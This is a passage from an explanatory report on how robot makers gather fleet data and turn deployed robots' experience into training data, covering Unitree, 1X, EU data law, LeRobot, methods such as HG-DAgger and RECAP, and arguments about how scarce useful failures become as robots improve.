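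The same robot could send much more. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a companion paper, found that the G1 continuously feeds microphone audio into its internal messaging system without indicating this to the user. It also found a camera stream with software for sending video to Amazon's cloud. But the researchers inspected only part of the traffic and could not confirm that audio or video left the robot. Their phrase "surveillance Trojan horses" overstates this evidence, though the undisclosed status reports are a fair reason for concern.

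The captured reports are almost useless for training. A policy that runs 20 to 50 times a second makes between 6,000 and 15,000 decisions in 300 seconds. One snapshot from that period might show an overheating motor, but not how the robot opened a drawer. On this evidence, the share of working hours that reaches the maker as recordings, *r* in the formula for a fleet's yield, was close to zero for the G1 in September 2025. Unitree could raise it with a software update, since the channel already exists.

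Unitree's prospectus lists 12 core technologies, ten of which are in mass production. The large model for its humanoids, which is supposed to run on a loop of data, training, evaluation and more data, is still in "basic research".

Robot makers may find it harder to get permission to collect data than to get the bandwidth to transmit it. Distributors brought in 38 percent of Unitree's revenue in 2025, and the end users of those robots may never sign anything with Unitree beyond an app's terms. Unitree's five largest customers accounted for only 12 percent of revenue, so the company couldn't get most of its data by negotiating with a few large customers.

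A factory has good reasons not to share its robots' data with the maker. Video of a production line shows unreleased products, the speed of each step and the number of defects. It also shows workers, who may object to a permanent camera on the floor. The model improved with this data would also go to the factory's competitors. And a robot with a permanent outside connection gives attackers a way into the factory's network. *Cybersecurity AI* describes how the G1 can be used to launch cyberattacks if it runs the right software.

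A maker could offer factories a discount in return for consent to collect their data. In the earlier example, an hour of teleoperated data cost about $53 with the cheaper robot. If a factory robot returned 200 equally useful hours a year, it would save its maker over $10,000 annually, about two thirds of a $16,000 purchase price. Hours in which a robot works alone are probably worth less, since nobody is showing it what to do, but even at a quarter of the value, the savings could cover a large discount. The factory could insist on blurred screens or storage on its own site as a condition.

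### Robots in the home

1X tells its customers that it needs their data. "If we don’t have your data, we can’t improve the product," its founder, Bernt Børnich, says in Ynet's *NEO*. Owners use its app to set the hours when a remote operator may take over the robot. The company promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video and to keep operators out of rooms the owner marks off limits. The Jerusalem Post reports that an operator can't take control without the owner's approval, though Børnich concedes that a security breach is always possible.

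Owners can also opt out of some collection and sharing, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which owners who share more data get a more capable robot.

Some of the controls limit 1X's useful data much more than others. Blurring faces removes almost nothing useful, because a policy that loads a dishwasher relies on images of hands and plates. Time windows reduce the number of recorded hours but don't make each hour less useful. Barring operators from a room removes a whole set of tasks from the data. If most owners exclude bathrooms, NEO will get very little practice at cleaning them, however many homes it is in.

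1X can get its customers' data more easily than Unitree can. It deals with owners through its own app, its operators are present in each session, and renters have to keep accepting its terms. But it has to persuade people to let strangers look around their homes, and the owners who agree may not have typical homes or habits.

### What the law lets a maker keep

Under the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a maker may use non-personal data from a connected product only if its contract with the user allows it. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product, so a factory in Germany that buys a humanoid decides whether the maker may train on the robot's joint and motor readings. A default setting isn't enough to give permission, but the sales contract can include it, and many buyers will probably sign without much thought.

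The act also lets users access the data their machines produce and have it sent to another company. Neither the user nor that company may use the data to develop a competing connected product. A robot-software firm such as Skild could arguably use it to train a model, since a model isn't a robot, though this is unsettled. Google couldn't receive the data this way, because the act excludes large platforms that the EU has designated as gatekeepers. The act also leaves out content such as video that users record, so it is unclear how much of a robot's camera footage is covered.

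The Data Act weakens the private data lead that the flywheel argument depends on. A maker's best customers can give the same recordings to someone else, though few will unless somebody pays them or makes it easy.

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also applies when recordings show identifiable people. The maker needs a legal basis for collecting images of workers, family members and visitors, and the owner can't consent on behalf of a guest. Sending such recordings to China requires extra safeguards. In 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok 530 million euros, mostly over transfers of European users' data to China. The United States has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' biometric and location data to China since April 2025.

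These rules matter most to the makers of the cheapest robots, such as Unitree, which earned 44 percent of its 2025 revenue outside China. Foreign makers with robots in Chinese factories face the reverse problem, because China requires a security assessment before companies export data it classes as important. Makers can avoid some of these restrictions by storing and training on data in the region where they collected it, but then they have several smaller datasets instead of one large one.

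### Publishing the data instead

Some owners of cheap robot arms share their recordings publicly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs an open-source robotics project called LeRobot. Its best-known arm is the 3D-printed SO-100, and in 2025 the parts for a pair cost roughly $230. The owner moves one arm by hand, the other copies it, and the software records camera video and the joint positions of both arms. The owner can then upload the dataset to Hugging Face's public hub with a single command.

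In 2025 Hugging Face used these recordings to train SmolVLA, a small robot foundation model. The company selected 481 community datasets with about 23,000 demonstrations and 10.6 million frames. At the usual 30 frames a second, that is only 98 hours, or 0.01 years on Goldberg's scale. Even so, pretraining on the community data raised the model's success rate on real SO-100 tasks from 52 to 78 percent.

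Many of the datasets come from different desks with different objects, and this variety probably helps. The average dataset has 48 demonstrations, close to the 50 per place that Lin and colleagues recommend. No company had to pay an operator or negotiate with 481 owners, and the hardware maker doesn't need access to anyone's network, because the owners have already chosen what to share.

Data from volunteers also needs cleaning. Some had described their tasks only as "Hold" or "Up", so the SmolVLA team used another model to write new descriptions. The team also had to work out by hand which camera was which. The tasks are mostly short and simple because people are learning to use their first robot arm. An SO-100 has hobby motors, a simple gripper and no touch sensors, so a robot can't learn from its recordings how hard to press.

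ABC-130K, a single project with better arms, has about 36 times as many hours of data. Volunteers would need to add about 17,000 datasets of the same size to match it.

Open data suits makers that sell to researchers. Unitree had published 43 open-source projects by February 2026, including software for teleoperation and for recording data on its robots. When a university publishes demonstrations from a G1, Unitree can download them without a contract or a hidden data channel. Its rivals can download them too, but the recordings fit the G1's body best, so Unitree gains the most. It may also sell more G1s, since laboratories have a reason to choose the robot with the most public data, and those sales could in turn lead to more public data.

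## How a working robot's experience becomes training data

Once a fleet's recordings reach the maker's servers, the company still needs a procedure for turning them into a better policy. Most of the recordings are routine, nobody has marked which attempts failed, and a model trained on the new data can turn out worse than the one already in use. Researchers have tested several such procedures on fleets of up to 96 robots.

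### One turn of the loop

*Physical AI* writes the procedure as four operations, which repeat for each version *k* of the policy:

$$
\begin{aligned}
B_k &= \text{Collect}(\pi_k, A_k)\\
D_{k+1} &= D_k \cup \text{Curate}(B_k)\\
(\tilde{\pi}, W_{k+1}) &= \text{TrainAndCalibrate}(D_{k+1}, W_k)\\
\pi_{k+1} &= \text{Accept}(\tilde{\pi}, \pi_k; E)
\end{aligned}
$$

1. Run the current policy *π* on the fleet, log every attempt, and upload a batch *B* chosen under a collection plan *A*.
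2. Label each attempt as a success or a failure, turn human takeovers into corrections, throw out faulty recordings, and add the rest to the training data *D*.
3. Train a candidate policy, *π̃*, on all the data so far. Use the same recordings to correct the simulator, *W*.
4. Test the candidate against the current policy on *E*, a set of conditions kept out of training. Release the candidate only if it does better.

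The survey's example is a fleet that opens drawers. Suppose it has 100 robots, and each opens 40 drawers a day. Of the 4,000 pulls, 200 fail or need an operator. The robots upload all 200, plus any pull with unusual force on the arm, since a drawer that nearly jammed is informative even if it opened. They upload only about one in twenty of the routine successes, which they include because a policy retrained only on difficult drawers could get worse at ordinary ones. That makes roughly 400 recordings instead of 4,000.

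Companies have to be selective because recordings can be very large. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with up to 96 robots, an attempt to pack a phone into its box took two to three minutes and produced 1.58 gigabytes of data. Sending that over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second would take more than ten minutes. The study's robots had a dedicated link 1,500 times as fast.

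Software can easily label a robot's attempts to open a drawer from the log, without a person watching the video. If the hand moved back 20 centimetres and the fingers stayed apart by the width of the handle, the drawer opened. If the fingers closed completely, they slipped off the handle.

When an operator takes over from the robot, the company separates the operator's movements from the policy's during curation. The operator's movements become a demonstration of how to recover, and the log keeps the operator's name so that the company can trace a bad habit to that person. The company then trains on the whole collection, and engineers adjust the simulated drawers until they stick as often as the real ones.

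The test uses drawers that weren't in the training data, some at the site where robots failed and some elsewhere. If the current policy opens 90 percent of these drawers and the candidate opens 95 percent, each needs about 435 attempts for a reliable comparison. At a minute per attempt, including closing the drawer, testing both takes about 14.5 hours of robot time. If the candidate does no better, the company keeps the old policy but can still use the new data in the next round.

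### Learning from corrections

Small errors compound when a policy has learned only from perfect demonstrations. Suppose a robot reaches for a drawer handle, but its hand arrives two centimetres to the left and the fingers close on nothing. No demonstrator did this, so the training data include no image of empty fingers beside a closed drawer. The policy outputs a movement that fitted the most similar training images, probably a pull. The hand moves away from the drawer into a position even less like the demonstrations. Recording additional perfect demonstrations wouldn't help much, because in all of them the hand would arrive in the right place.

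In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy runs, and an expert gives the right movement for each situation it gets into. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. With DAgger, doubling the length of a task doubles the extra error instead of quadrupling it, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little added error.

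Plain DAgger is awkward with a robot arm, since a person looking at a picture of a gripper can't easily say how far each of seven joints should turn. In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail, corrects it and hands control back. When the robot misses the drawer handle, the person opens the fingers, moves the hand two centimetres to the right and grips the handle. The next version of the policy can then train on an example of what to do after missing a handle.

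*SOP* (2026), a study by AgiBot, compared corrections with extra demonstrations, starting from a model trained on half of the team's 160 hours of recordings. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the model's success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 percent. Three hours of running the policy with people stepping in to correct it raised the rate from 57.1 to 80.0 percent. Even if four robots ran the whole time, that is only 12 robot-hours, each of which improved the success rate about 40 times as much as an hour of extra demonstrations.

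With ten robots and three hours, the same team trained a single policy that succeeded in 94 percent of attempts at restocking grocery shelves, 96 percent at folding laundry and 98 percent at assembling boxes. The grocery result may be somewhat inflated, because a typical training session included about 70 percent of the 40 test objects.

Taking control of a robot to correct its mistakes is a limited way to teach it. In π*0.6, a paper from Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out that taking over disrupts the robot's movement and that even expert operators don't correct it consistently. Takeovers fix large mistakes but do little for finer qualities such as speed.

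HG-DAgger also needs someone to watch the robot the whole time, even if that person steps in for only one minute in twenty. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that does the watching automatically. A world model predicts what the cameras will show over the next few moments. One detector compares these predictions with the moments just before past takeovers, and another checks whether the scene is unlike anything in the earlier data. If either raises an alarm, a person looks and decides whether to take over.

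Liu and colleagues tested Sirius-Fleet on 12 simulated and 10 real tasks over three rounds, with 100 attempts per task in each round. The success rate without human help rose by 13 percent in simulation and 45 percent on real robots. Robots and people together succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, and alarms became less frequent each round. The system loosens its alarm threshold for tasks where people rarely step in. It needed constant human supervision in the first round because it had no earlier takeovers to learn from. The study had only five human operators.

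### Learning from the robot's own attempts

In the drawer example, the fleet made 3,800 successful pulls in a day without help. HG-DAgger learns mainly from the moments when a person had control. RECAP, a reinforcement learning method from Physical Intelligence, also learns from what the robot did alone, including its failures.

RECAP begins by having people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Developers then train a second network, the value function, to estimate from camera images how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts count as a very large number of steps. These labels are enough for the value function to learn that a hand holding the handle is closer to opening the drawer than a hand that has slipped off.

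The value function makes it possible to judge individual movements within an attempt. The advantage of the movements over the next *N* steps is

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

The reward *r* is −1 for each step, so *V* is minus the estimated number of steps remaining. Suppose 400 steps remain when the hand starts moving towards the drawer. If 320 remain after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot has made faster progress than expected. If the hand instead misses the handle and 390 steps remain, the advantage is −40.

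Developers then retrain the policy on everything, good and bad. Each example includes a short text label, "Advantage: positive" if the advantage was above a threshold set for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. All human corrections count as positive. The policy learns what both good and bad movements look like, and at work it receives the positive label every time. Developers can also strengthen the effect with a setting *β*:

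$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive},\, o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The fraction is greater than 1 for movements that are more common among the good examples, so a larger *β* makes the policy choose them more often, but too large a *β* produces aggressive movements. At *β* = 1 the formula reduces to the policy with the positive label.

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task. RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

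For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team used two rounds of 300 unaided attempts on four robots, with no corrections. The success rate passed 90 percent after the first round, and by the end the robots finished 50 percent more items per hour. Practice therefore made the robots faster, which corrections do little to achieve.

Box assembly was harder. Each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers, which would take 160 robot-hours if every attempt used the full ten minutes allowed in the tests. After the first round, the success rate rose but the number of boxes per hour fell. After the second, output was double its starting level. A company's decision to release the first version would have depended on whether it judged by success rate or output.

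Other groups have since adopted the approach. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoids that work in shops. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 AgiBot robots and reached an average success rate of 95 percent. RECAP collects a batch of attempts and then retrains, but this system updates the policy while the robots work. Its biggest gains were on tasks lasting three to five minutes, such as brewing tea, where small errors have more time to compound.

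### Which successes to copy

A simpler idea is to copy the robot's successful attempts and ignore the failures. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested this on packing a phone into its box, using 16 robots. The starting policy, which had already been trained on human corrections, succeeded 79.2 percent of the time. Training on all the robots' successes equally lowered the success rate to 64.2 percent.

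The method that worked used failures to choose which successes to practise. The software takes up to three seconds recorded just before each failure and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar moments. It then trains the policy more often on those moments and the second of movement on either side of them. If one robot drops the charger while placing it, the policy practises the movements of robots that were in nearly the same position and didn't drop it. With this change, the same 16 robots reached 86.7 percent.

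The researchers applied the method to five tasks, with fleets of 16 to 96 robots, and gave each policy 120 attempts on two robots that had contributed no training data:

| Task | Robots used for training | After human corrections | After learning from the fleet's own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Unplugging a phone and plugging in its charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
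| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

People teleoperating the same robots succeeded in only about 81 percent of attempts on average. The final policies were therefore better at these tasks than the operators, which is a good reason to eventually stop relying on corrections.

The study also reports that its method beat RECAP on every task, but RECAP had only one round of training. Amin and colleagues needed two for the boxes, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. In *SOP*, corrections did better than RECAP, most clearly on groceries, where the variety of objects makes it hard to train an accurate value function. Together, the results suggest using corrections while the policy still makes large mistakes and the robots' own experience after that.

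### Why four robots weren't four times as fast

A larger fleet speeds up learning only if the extra robots shorten the time to reach a given success rate. *SOP* measured this on grocery restocking, with people correcting one, two or four robots for up to three hours. The robot-minutes in the table are the number of robots multiplied by the time to reach 80 percent success.

| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Speedup | Robot-minutes | Success after 180 minutes |
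|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 1.0 | 174 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 1.4 | 253 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 2.4 | 287 | 92.5% |

Four robots took 72 minutes, using 65 percent more robot time in total than one robot did. They would have needed only 43 minutes if their data had been as useful, minute for minute, as one robot's. The team calls this scaling near-linear, which overstates the result.

One likely cause is that all three runs trained the model on the same four processors, so it went through about the same number of training steps per minute however many robots were sending data. A policy needs some minimum number of steps to learn from a correction, and adding robots doesn't reduce that number. If part of the time is fixed and the rest is inversely proportional to the number of robots, the one-robot and four-robot results give a total of about 38 minutes plus 136 minutes divided by the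 number of robots. Under that formula, no fleet could be more than 4.6 times as fast as one robot.

However, the formula predicts 106 minutes for two robots, and they took 127. Another cause is probably that robots running the same policy make the same mistakes. If four robots all drop the same carton in the same minute, people correct the same error four times. A single robot would make its next attempt with a policy that had already begun to learn from the first correction.

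Delays in sending data probably matter much less. Each robot uploads a recording when an attempt ends, receives a new policy within seconds or tens of seconds, and loads it between attempts. Over 72 minutes these delays add up to little, unless the attempts are long.

The measurements are also rough. The single robot reached 80 percent only six minutes before the three-hour limit and finished at 80.5 percent. Even with 200 test attempts, a success rate near 80 percent has a margin of error of about five points either way. Because the rate was rising so slowly, a small measurement error can shift the recorded time to reach 80 percent by half an hour or more, so the real speedup could be well above or below 2.4.

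This uncertainty makes it hard to predict how a larger fleet would perform. For 16 robots, the formula with a fixed part gives 46 minutes. If every doubling of the fleet instead helped as much as the average of these two, the result would be 30 minutes.

Four robots can still be worth paying for. If each has an operator earning $25 an hour, wages rise from about $72 with one robot to $120 with four, but the company gets a policy 102 minutes sooner that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The four robots also reached a higher success rate within the three hours, partly because they recorded at different workstations, so the policy couldn't adapt to the quirks of just one.

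*Learning from Fleet Experience* went further, testing fleets of up to 96 robots. When the robots learned from human corrections, adding robots helped at first, but then the gains stopped on two of the hardest tasks, and the success rate fell on stool assembly. The researchers suggest that operators may have been unable to keep up. When the robots learned from their own attempts, results mostly kept improving with fleet size, although training with only eight robots left two tasks worse than before. Every robot had the same amount of collection time, so larger fleets also recorded more hours in total, and the study can't separate the effect of more robots from that of more data.

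A large fleet also has frequent faults. During one day with 96 robots, something failed every 22 minutes on average, usually a computer or network connection. Because the other robots kept working, the fleet lost only 1.3 percent of its total robot time to faults. If every policy update had waited for each robot to finish an attempt, the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts.

### A loop in a working library

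All of these fleets practised on test tasks. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that did useful work instead. Scanford, an arm on a wheeled base with a camera on its wrist, photographed shelves in Stanford's East Asia Library so that librarians could check which books were missing. It worked four hours a day for ten days over two weeks. A vision-language model read the titles and call numbers on the spines, many of them faded or in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

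The labels came from the library's catalogue, which lists the books that belong in each section and their order. Software compared the model's reading of each image with this list and kept only the images that matched well. Of 8,232 images, 5,019 passed, and the researchers retrained the model on them.

The model identified 32 percent of the books in 71 hand-labelled images that weren't in the training data before this training, and 71.8 percent afterwards. Its accuracy on related tasks also rose, from 24.8 to 46.6 percent on difficult images of English text from outside the library and from 30.8 to 38.0 percent on difficult Chinese text.

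Nearly all of the gain came from the first hour and a half of scanning, about 1,350 images. The informative share *i* in the formula for a fleet's yield was therefore high at first and then dropped quickly. Moving the robot to a different kind of collection might have raised it again.

Scanford scanned 2,103 shelves, which librarians estimated would have taken them 18.7 hours. People had to step in 26 times, for less than five minutes each, usually because the robot had drifted off course in the aisle. That comes to at most 2.2 hours of help, so the robot saved the library at least 16.5 hours, not counting the work of building and setting it up.

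This is good evidence that a robot can do useful work and collect training data at the same time. It is weaker evidence for the flywheel behind cheap humanoids, because the improved model reads text and doesn't control the arm. Engineers had programmed the arm to stop at fixed heights, and its movement did not improve. A photograph of a book spine also needs no record of movement or force, so it is much easier to turn into training data than an attempt to open a drawer.

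### What the loop needs

The library loop worked because the catalogue made it very easy to check answers. Early robot-learning projects concentrated on grasping for a similar reason, since a gripper can sense whether it is holding something. *Physical AI* describes one study that collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts on up to 14 robots. It also describes QT-Opt, in which robots trained on 580,000 grasp attempts picked up unfamiliar objects 96 percent of the time.

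For other tasks, people usually judge the result. In the 96-robot run, operators labelled 9,834 attempts in one day, which would take 27 hours at ten seconds each. They also had to unpack each phone box so that the robot could try again, which would take another 164 hours at one minute each. Robots in real use need little resetting, because a robot that has folded one towel moves on to the next. People still have to label the results, unless a sensor, a customer's complaint or another model can provide the label.

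The loop also becomes unaffordable if robots need help too often. Scanford needed help for at most 5 percent of its working time. At that rate, one person could look after ten robots, which would only occasionally have to wait for help. If a fleet needs help for half of its working time, its data costs closer to what ordinary teleoperation data does. Robots need less help as the policy improves, so the loop is most expensive at the beginning, before they have earned much.

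The last requirement is easy to neglect because nothing visibly breaks without it. Each time a company picks the best candidate on the same test drawers, it favours policies that happen to suit those drawers. Chance can also make a candidate look better than it is. If ten candidates all open 90 percent of drawers and the company tests each on 100 attempts, the luckiest will score about 95 percent. The company would release it as an improvement, but it would work no better for customers.

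*Physical AI* recommends replacing the test conditions occasionally and keeping a final set for reporting results. A growing fleet makes new conditions easy to find. When a customer in a new building buys robots, the company can test the candidate model on that building's drawers before training on any recordings from there.

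## Why useful data thins out as robots get better

A fleet's most useful data comes from failures, human corrections and situations that are new to the policy. These all become rarer as the policy improves, so the informative share of the fleet's hours, *i* in the yield formula, tends to fall just as the robots become good enough to sell in large numbers.

Chris Paxton based his July 2026 case against deployment flywheels, published on It Can Think, on this problem. He argues that a working robot fails too rarely to improve quickly even at its own job, and that a job narrow enough for 97 to 99.9 percent success teaches a robot little about the next one. He notes that Kyle Vedder of Physical Intelligence has made similar points in a shorter post.

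### The supply of failures

Suppose a company has 100 robots, each making 500 attempts a day. The table shows how many failures they produce, and how many robots the company would need to keep seeing 5,000 failures a day.

| Success rate | Failures a day from 100 robots | Robots needed for 5,000 failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 100 |
| 97% | 1,500 | 333 |
| 99% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 10,000 |

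When the success rate rises from 90 to 99.9 percent, a fleet must be 100 times larger to produce the same number of failures. The shortage is worse for any one kind of failure. If 4 percent of failures involve a torn carton, the fleet has 200 torn-carton failures a day at 90 percent success and two a day at 99.9 percent. Collecting 50 examples takes a quarter of a day at 90 percent and 25 days at 99.9 percent.

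A simple model shows how this slows a company down. Let *f* be the failure rate, *N* the number of robots and *a* the attempts each makes per day, and assume that every *K* failures teach the policy enough to halve *f*. Then after *t* days

$$\frac{1}{f(t)} = \frac{1}{f_0} + \frac{\ln 2}{K}\,N a\,t$$

where $f_0$ is the starting failure rate. The left side is the average number of attempts per failure, and it grows by the same amount every day. With 100 robots and a *K* of 5,000, chosen only for illustration, it grows by about seven a day. Getting from 90 to 95 percent success takes a day and a half. Getting from 90 to 99.9 percent takes 143 days, and half of that time goes on the final step from 99.8 to 99.9. In practice the end is probably slower still, since engineers fix the common faults early and the remaining ones have less to do with each other.

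A cheap robot also saves more money per observed failure as failures become rarer. At 31 attempts an hour, or 500 in two shifts, a robot with a 99.9 percent success rate fails about once every 32 hours. If one person looks after 100 robots, a robot-hour in the earlier cost example costs $3.17 for a $16,000 machine and $17.17 for a $100,000 one. Observing one failure therefore costs about $100 with the cheap robot and $550 with the expensive one. Most of that cost comes from the robot's price, though a paying customer may cover it.

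Showing that a robot succeeds 99.9 percent of the time also takes many attempts. A robot with failure rate *p* gets through *n* attempts without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. By the resulting "rule of three," *n* attempts with no failures give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, which takes one robot six days and 100 robots about an hour.

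A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, while one that fails once in 10,000 passes about three times in four. A company that wants to prove 99.9 percent reliability quickly therefore needs a robot that is much more reliable than that, and strictly speaking it has to repeat the test whenever it changes the policy.

### Xiaomi's nut station

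The nut-inserting humanoid that Paxton cites as an example of slow progress works in the car factory of Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars. It takes self-tapping nuts from a feeder and places them on a fixture, and a machine then fastens them to the car's floor panel. According to Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*, a nut jams if the grooves inside it don't line up with a pin. The robot's grip also varies from one nut to the next, and magnetism pulls the nut out of position.

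In March 2026 Xiaomi reported that the robot had worked alone for three hours, matched the line's fastest pace of 76 seconds a cycle, and placed the nuts on both sides correctly 90.2 percent of the time. By July that rate was 98 percent, according to Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the rate for the factory's human workers is one percentage point higher.

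At 76 seconds a cycle, an eight-hour shift has about 380 cycles. The robot would have failed 37 times a shift in March and about eight times in July. At a 99.9 percent success rate, it would fail roughly once every two and a half shifts.

The robot went from about 10 attempts per failure to 50 in four months, a gain of ten a month. Under the simple model above, it would match the workers' 100 attempts per failure in another five months. Reaching 99.9 percent, or 1,000 attempts per failure, would take about eight years, too long for one station to rely only on its own mistakes. Xiaomi could shorten this by adding stations, improving the fingers or using a better pretrained model, and some of the gain so far may have come from changes like these instead of from factory data.

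The 98 percent figure is also uncertain. Christa points out in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that Xiaomi hasn't made clear how many cycles it counted, what it counted as an error, or whether people helped. If the figure came from another three-hour run, the robot failed about three times in 142 cycles, and its true success rate could be anywhere from 94 to 99 percent.

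Xiaomi's general model offers some evidence on the other half of Paxton's argument. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that Xiaomi pretrained the model on recordings from handheld grippers in homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. Of the roughly 10,000 hours used for post-training, more than 7,200 came from Xiaomi's own robots in household settings. Christa, by contrast, takes the model as a sign of how heavily Xiaomi relies on data from its own production. The paper describes data from teleoperated robots as "highly redundant" and concentrated on a narrow range of tasks and places.

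So Xiaomi, which has humanoids in its own factory, got the data for its general model elsewhere. This fits Paxton's view, but it is weak evidence about large fleets, because a few robots at a few stations could never have recorded 100,000 hours. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's robot only recently completed its first eight-hour factory shift, at a different station, where it sorts side covers for the centre console.

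### How many situations there are

Paxton uses a counting argument to explain why one job teaches a robot so little about the next. A two-armed robot on wheels needs at least 18 numbers to describe its position: three for where it stands and which way it faces, one for the height of its torso, six for the position and angle of each hand, and one for each gripper. Every object nearby adds six more. If each number can take just ten values, the number of possible situations with *N* objects is

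$$10^{\,18+6N}$$

The number of possible situations is $10^{24}$ with one object, $10^{48}$ with five (close to the number of atoms in the Earth), and $10^{78}$ with ten. No fleet could encounter more than a tiny fraction of them, however cheap its robots were.

Ten values per number is a coarse grid. Over a metre of reach, the values are 11 centimetres apart, and a hand two centimetres off can miss a drawer handle. With 100 values per number, a single object already gives $10^{48}$ situations.

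But the count is a poor guide to how much data a robot needs. Paxton grants that the useful regions of this space are "relatively limited", because in nearly all combinations the hands are nowhere near anything. Models also generalise between situations. The bottle-pouring task that Lin and colleagues studied involves one gripper and three objects (a bottle, a mug and a coaster), so it takes 25 numbers to describe each situation, which gives $10^{25}$ situations. Yet a policy learned to do the task fairly well in new places from a few hundred demonstrations.

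Engineers can make generalising easier by how they represent movements in the data. Xiaomi's model represents each arm movement relative to the hand's current position, so reaching ten centimetres forward produces the same numbers at the sink as at the table. The robot doesn't have to relearn the movement for every spot in the room.

Unfamiliar kinds of object are a bigger problem than unfamiliar positions. Liu Lige, who heads work on warehouse robots at the Chinese delivery company JD Logistics, told Gasgoo that laboratories collect data with parcels of standard shapes, while real warehouses have reflective packaging, soft bags and tangled tape. Nobody knows how many such kinds of object there are, but Paxton's argument holds as long as there are many and a robot doing one narrow job meets few of them.

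### Failures the customer never sees

Liu's examples also suggest a response, since the odd parcels turned up during warehouse work. Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist at Nomagic, whose robots pick and pack online orders, makes this case most forcefully in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that rare cases show up only in production, so a robot gets from an impressive demonstration to 99.9 percent through deployment, not pretraining.

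Wulfmeier and Paxton agree on the standard robots have to meet. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, Wulfmeier calls an 80 percent success rate "basically useless" in a warehouse and says that automation is often not worth the money if a robot needs human help even once an hour. At 31 attempts an hour, one failure an hour means a success rate of about 97 percent, the bottom of Paxton's range.

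They disagree about whether the learned policy has to meet that standard alone. Nomagic surrounds its policy with older, conventionally programmed software that catches errors and enforces safety, so the customer gets a reliable system while the policy is still making mistakes. If the policy fails once in ten attempts and the whole system once in 1,000, Nomagic records 100 policy failures for each one the customer notices. This avoids much of the shortage in the table above, because the customer's requirement no longer limits how many failures Nomagic can record. It works only where older software can already do most of the job, as it can for picking boxes but not for folding laundry.

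Nomagic's first deployed policy targeted the most common cases in which its robots got stuck and called for help. The company says this roughly halved the rate of such calls at Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer. Its robots also make two million successful picks a month for the fashion retailer Zalando alone. Even at a 99.9 percent success rate, that volume would produce about 2,000 failures a month to learn from.

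These results come from the company itself and cover the task its robots already do. They address Paxton's point about the supply of failures but not the one about general ability. Nomagic plans to use the same approach with a different gripper, which lifts shoeboxes without losing the lids. Wulfmeier calls this a first direct test of how well experience transfers.

### One failure, many demonstrations

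Paxton objects that waiting for failures is inefficient because a robot "never fully explore[s] a failure mode". It may drop a torn carton, have a person fix the problem, and not encounter another torn carton for a month. But after seeing that failure, a company can deliberately record 49 more examples. Fifty demonstrations cost about $70 at the hourly teleoperation price given earlier, not counting the work of tearing the cartons.

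Engineers have to find the useful recordings among thousands of routine ones. *Behavior Graphs* (2026) proposes software that groups similar stretches of behaviour across many attempts, links them in the order they occur, and connects them to success or failure. Engineers can then see which sequence of movements tends to fail and collect data for that part of the task.

*F4R* (2026) tests a related method, which reconstructs the situations in which a policy failed and trains on them. Over two rounds, average success on two tasks rose from 62.5 to 92.5 percent. Success at putting fruit in a basket rose from 65 to 100 percent, then slipped to 95. Success at putting a cup on a coaster fell from 60 to 50 percent, then rose to 90. The rates are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests about 20 attempts per test, so the early drop on the cup task could be chance. The policies started out failing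 more than a third of the time, when failures are easy to find, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work at 99 percent success.

### Homes, many sites and shared data

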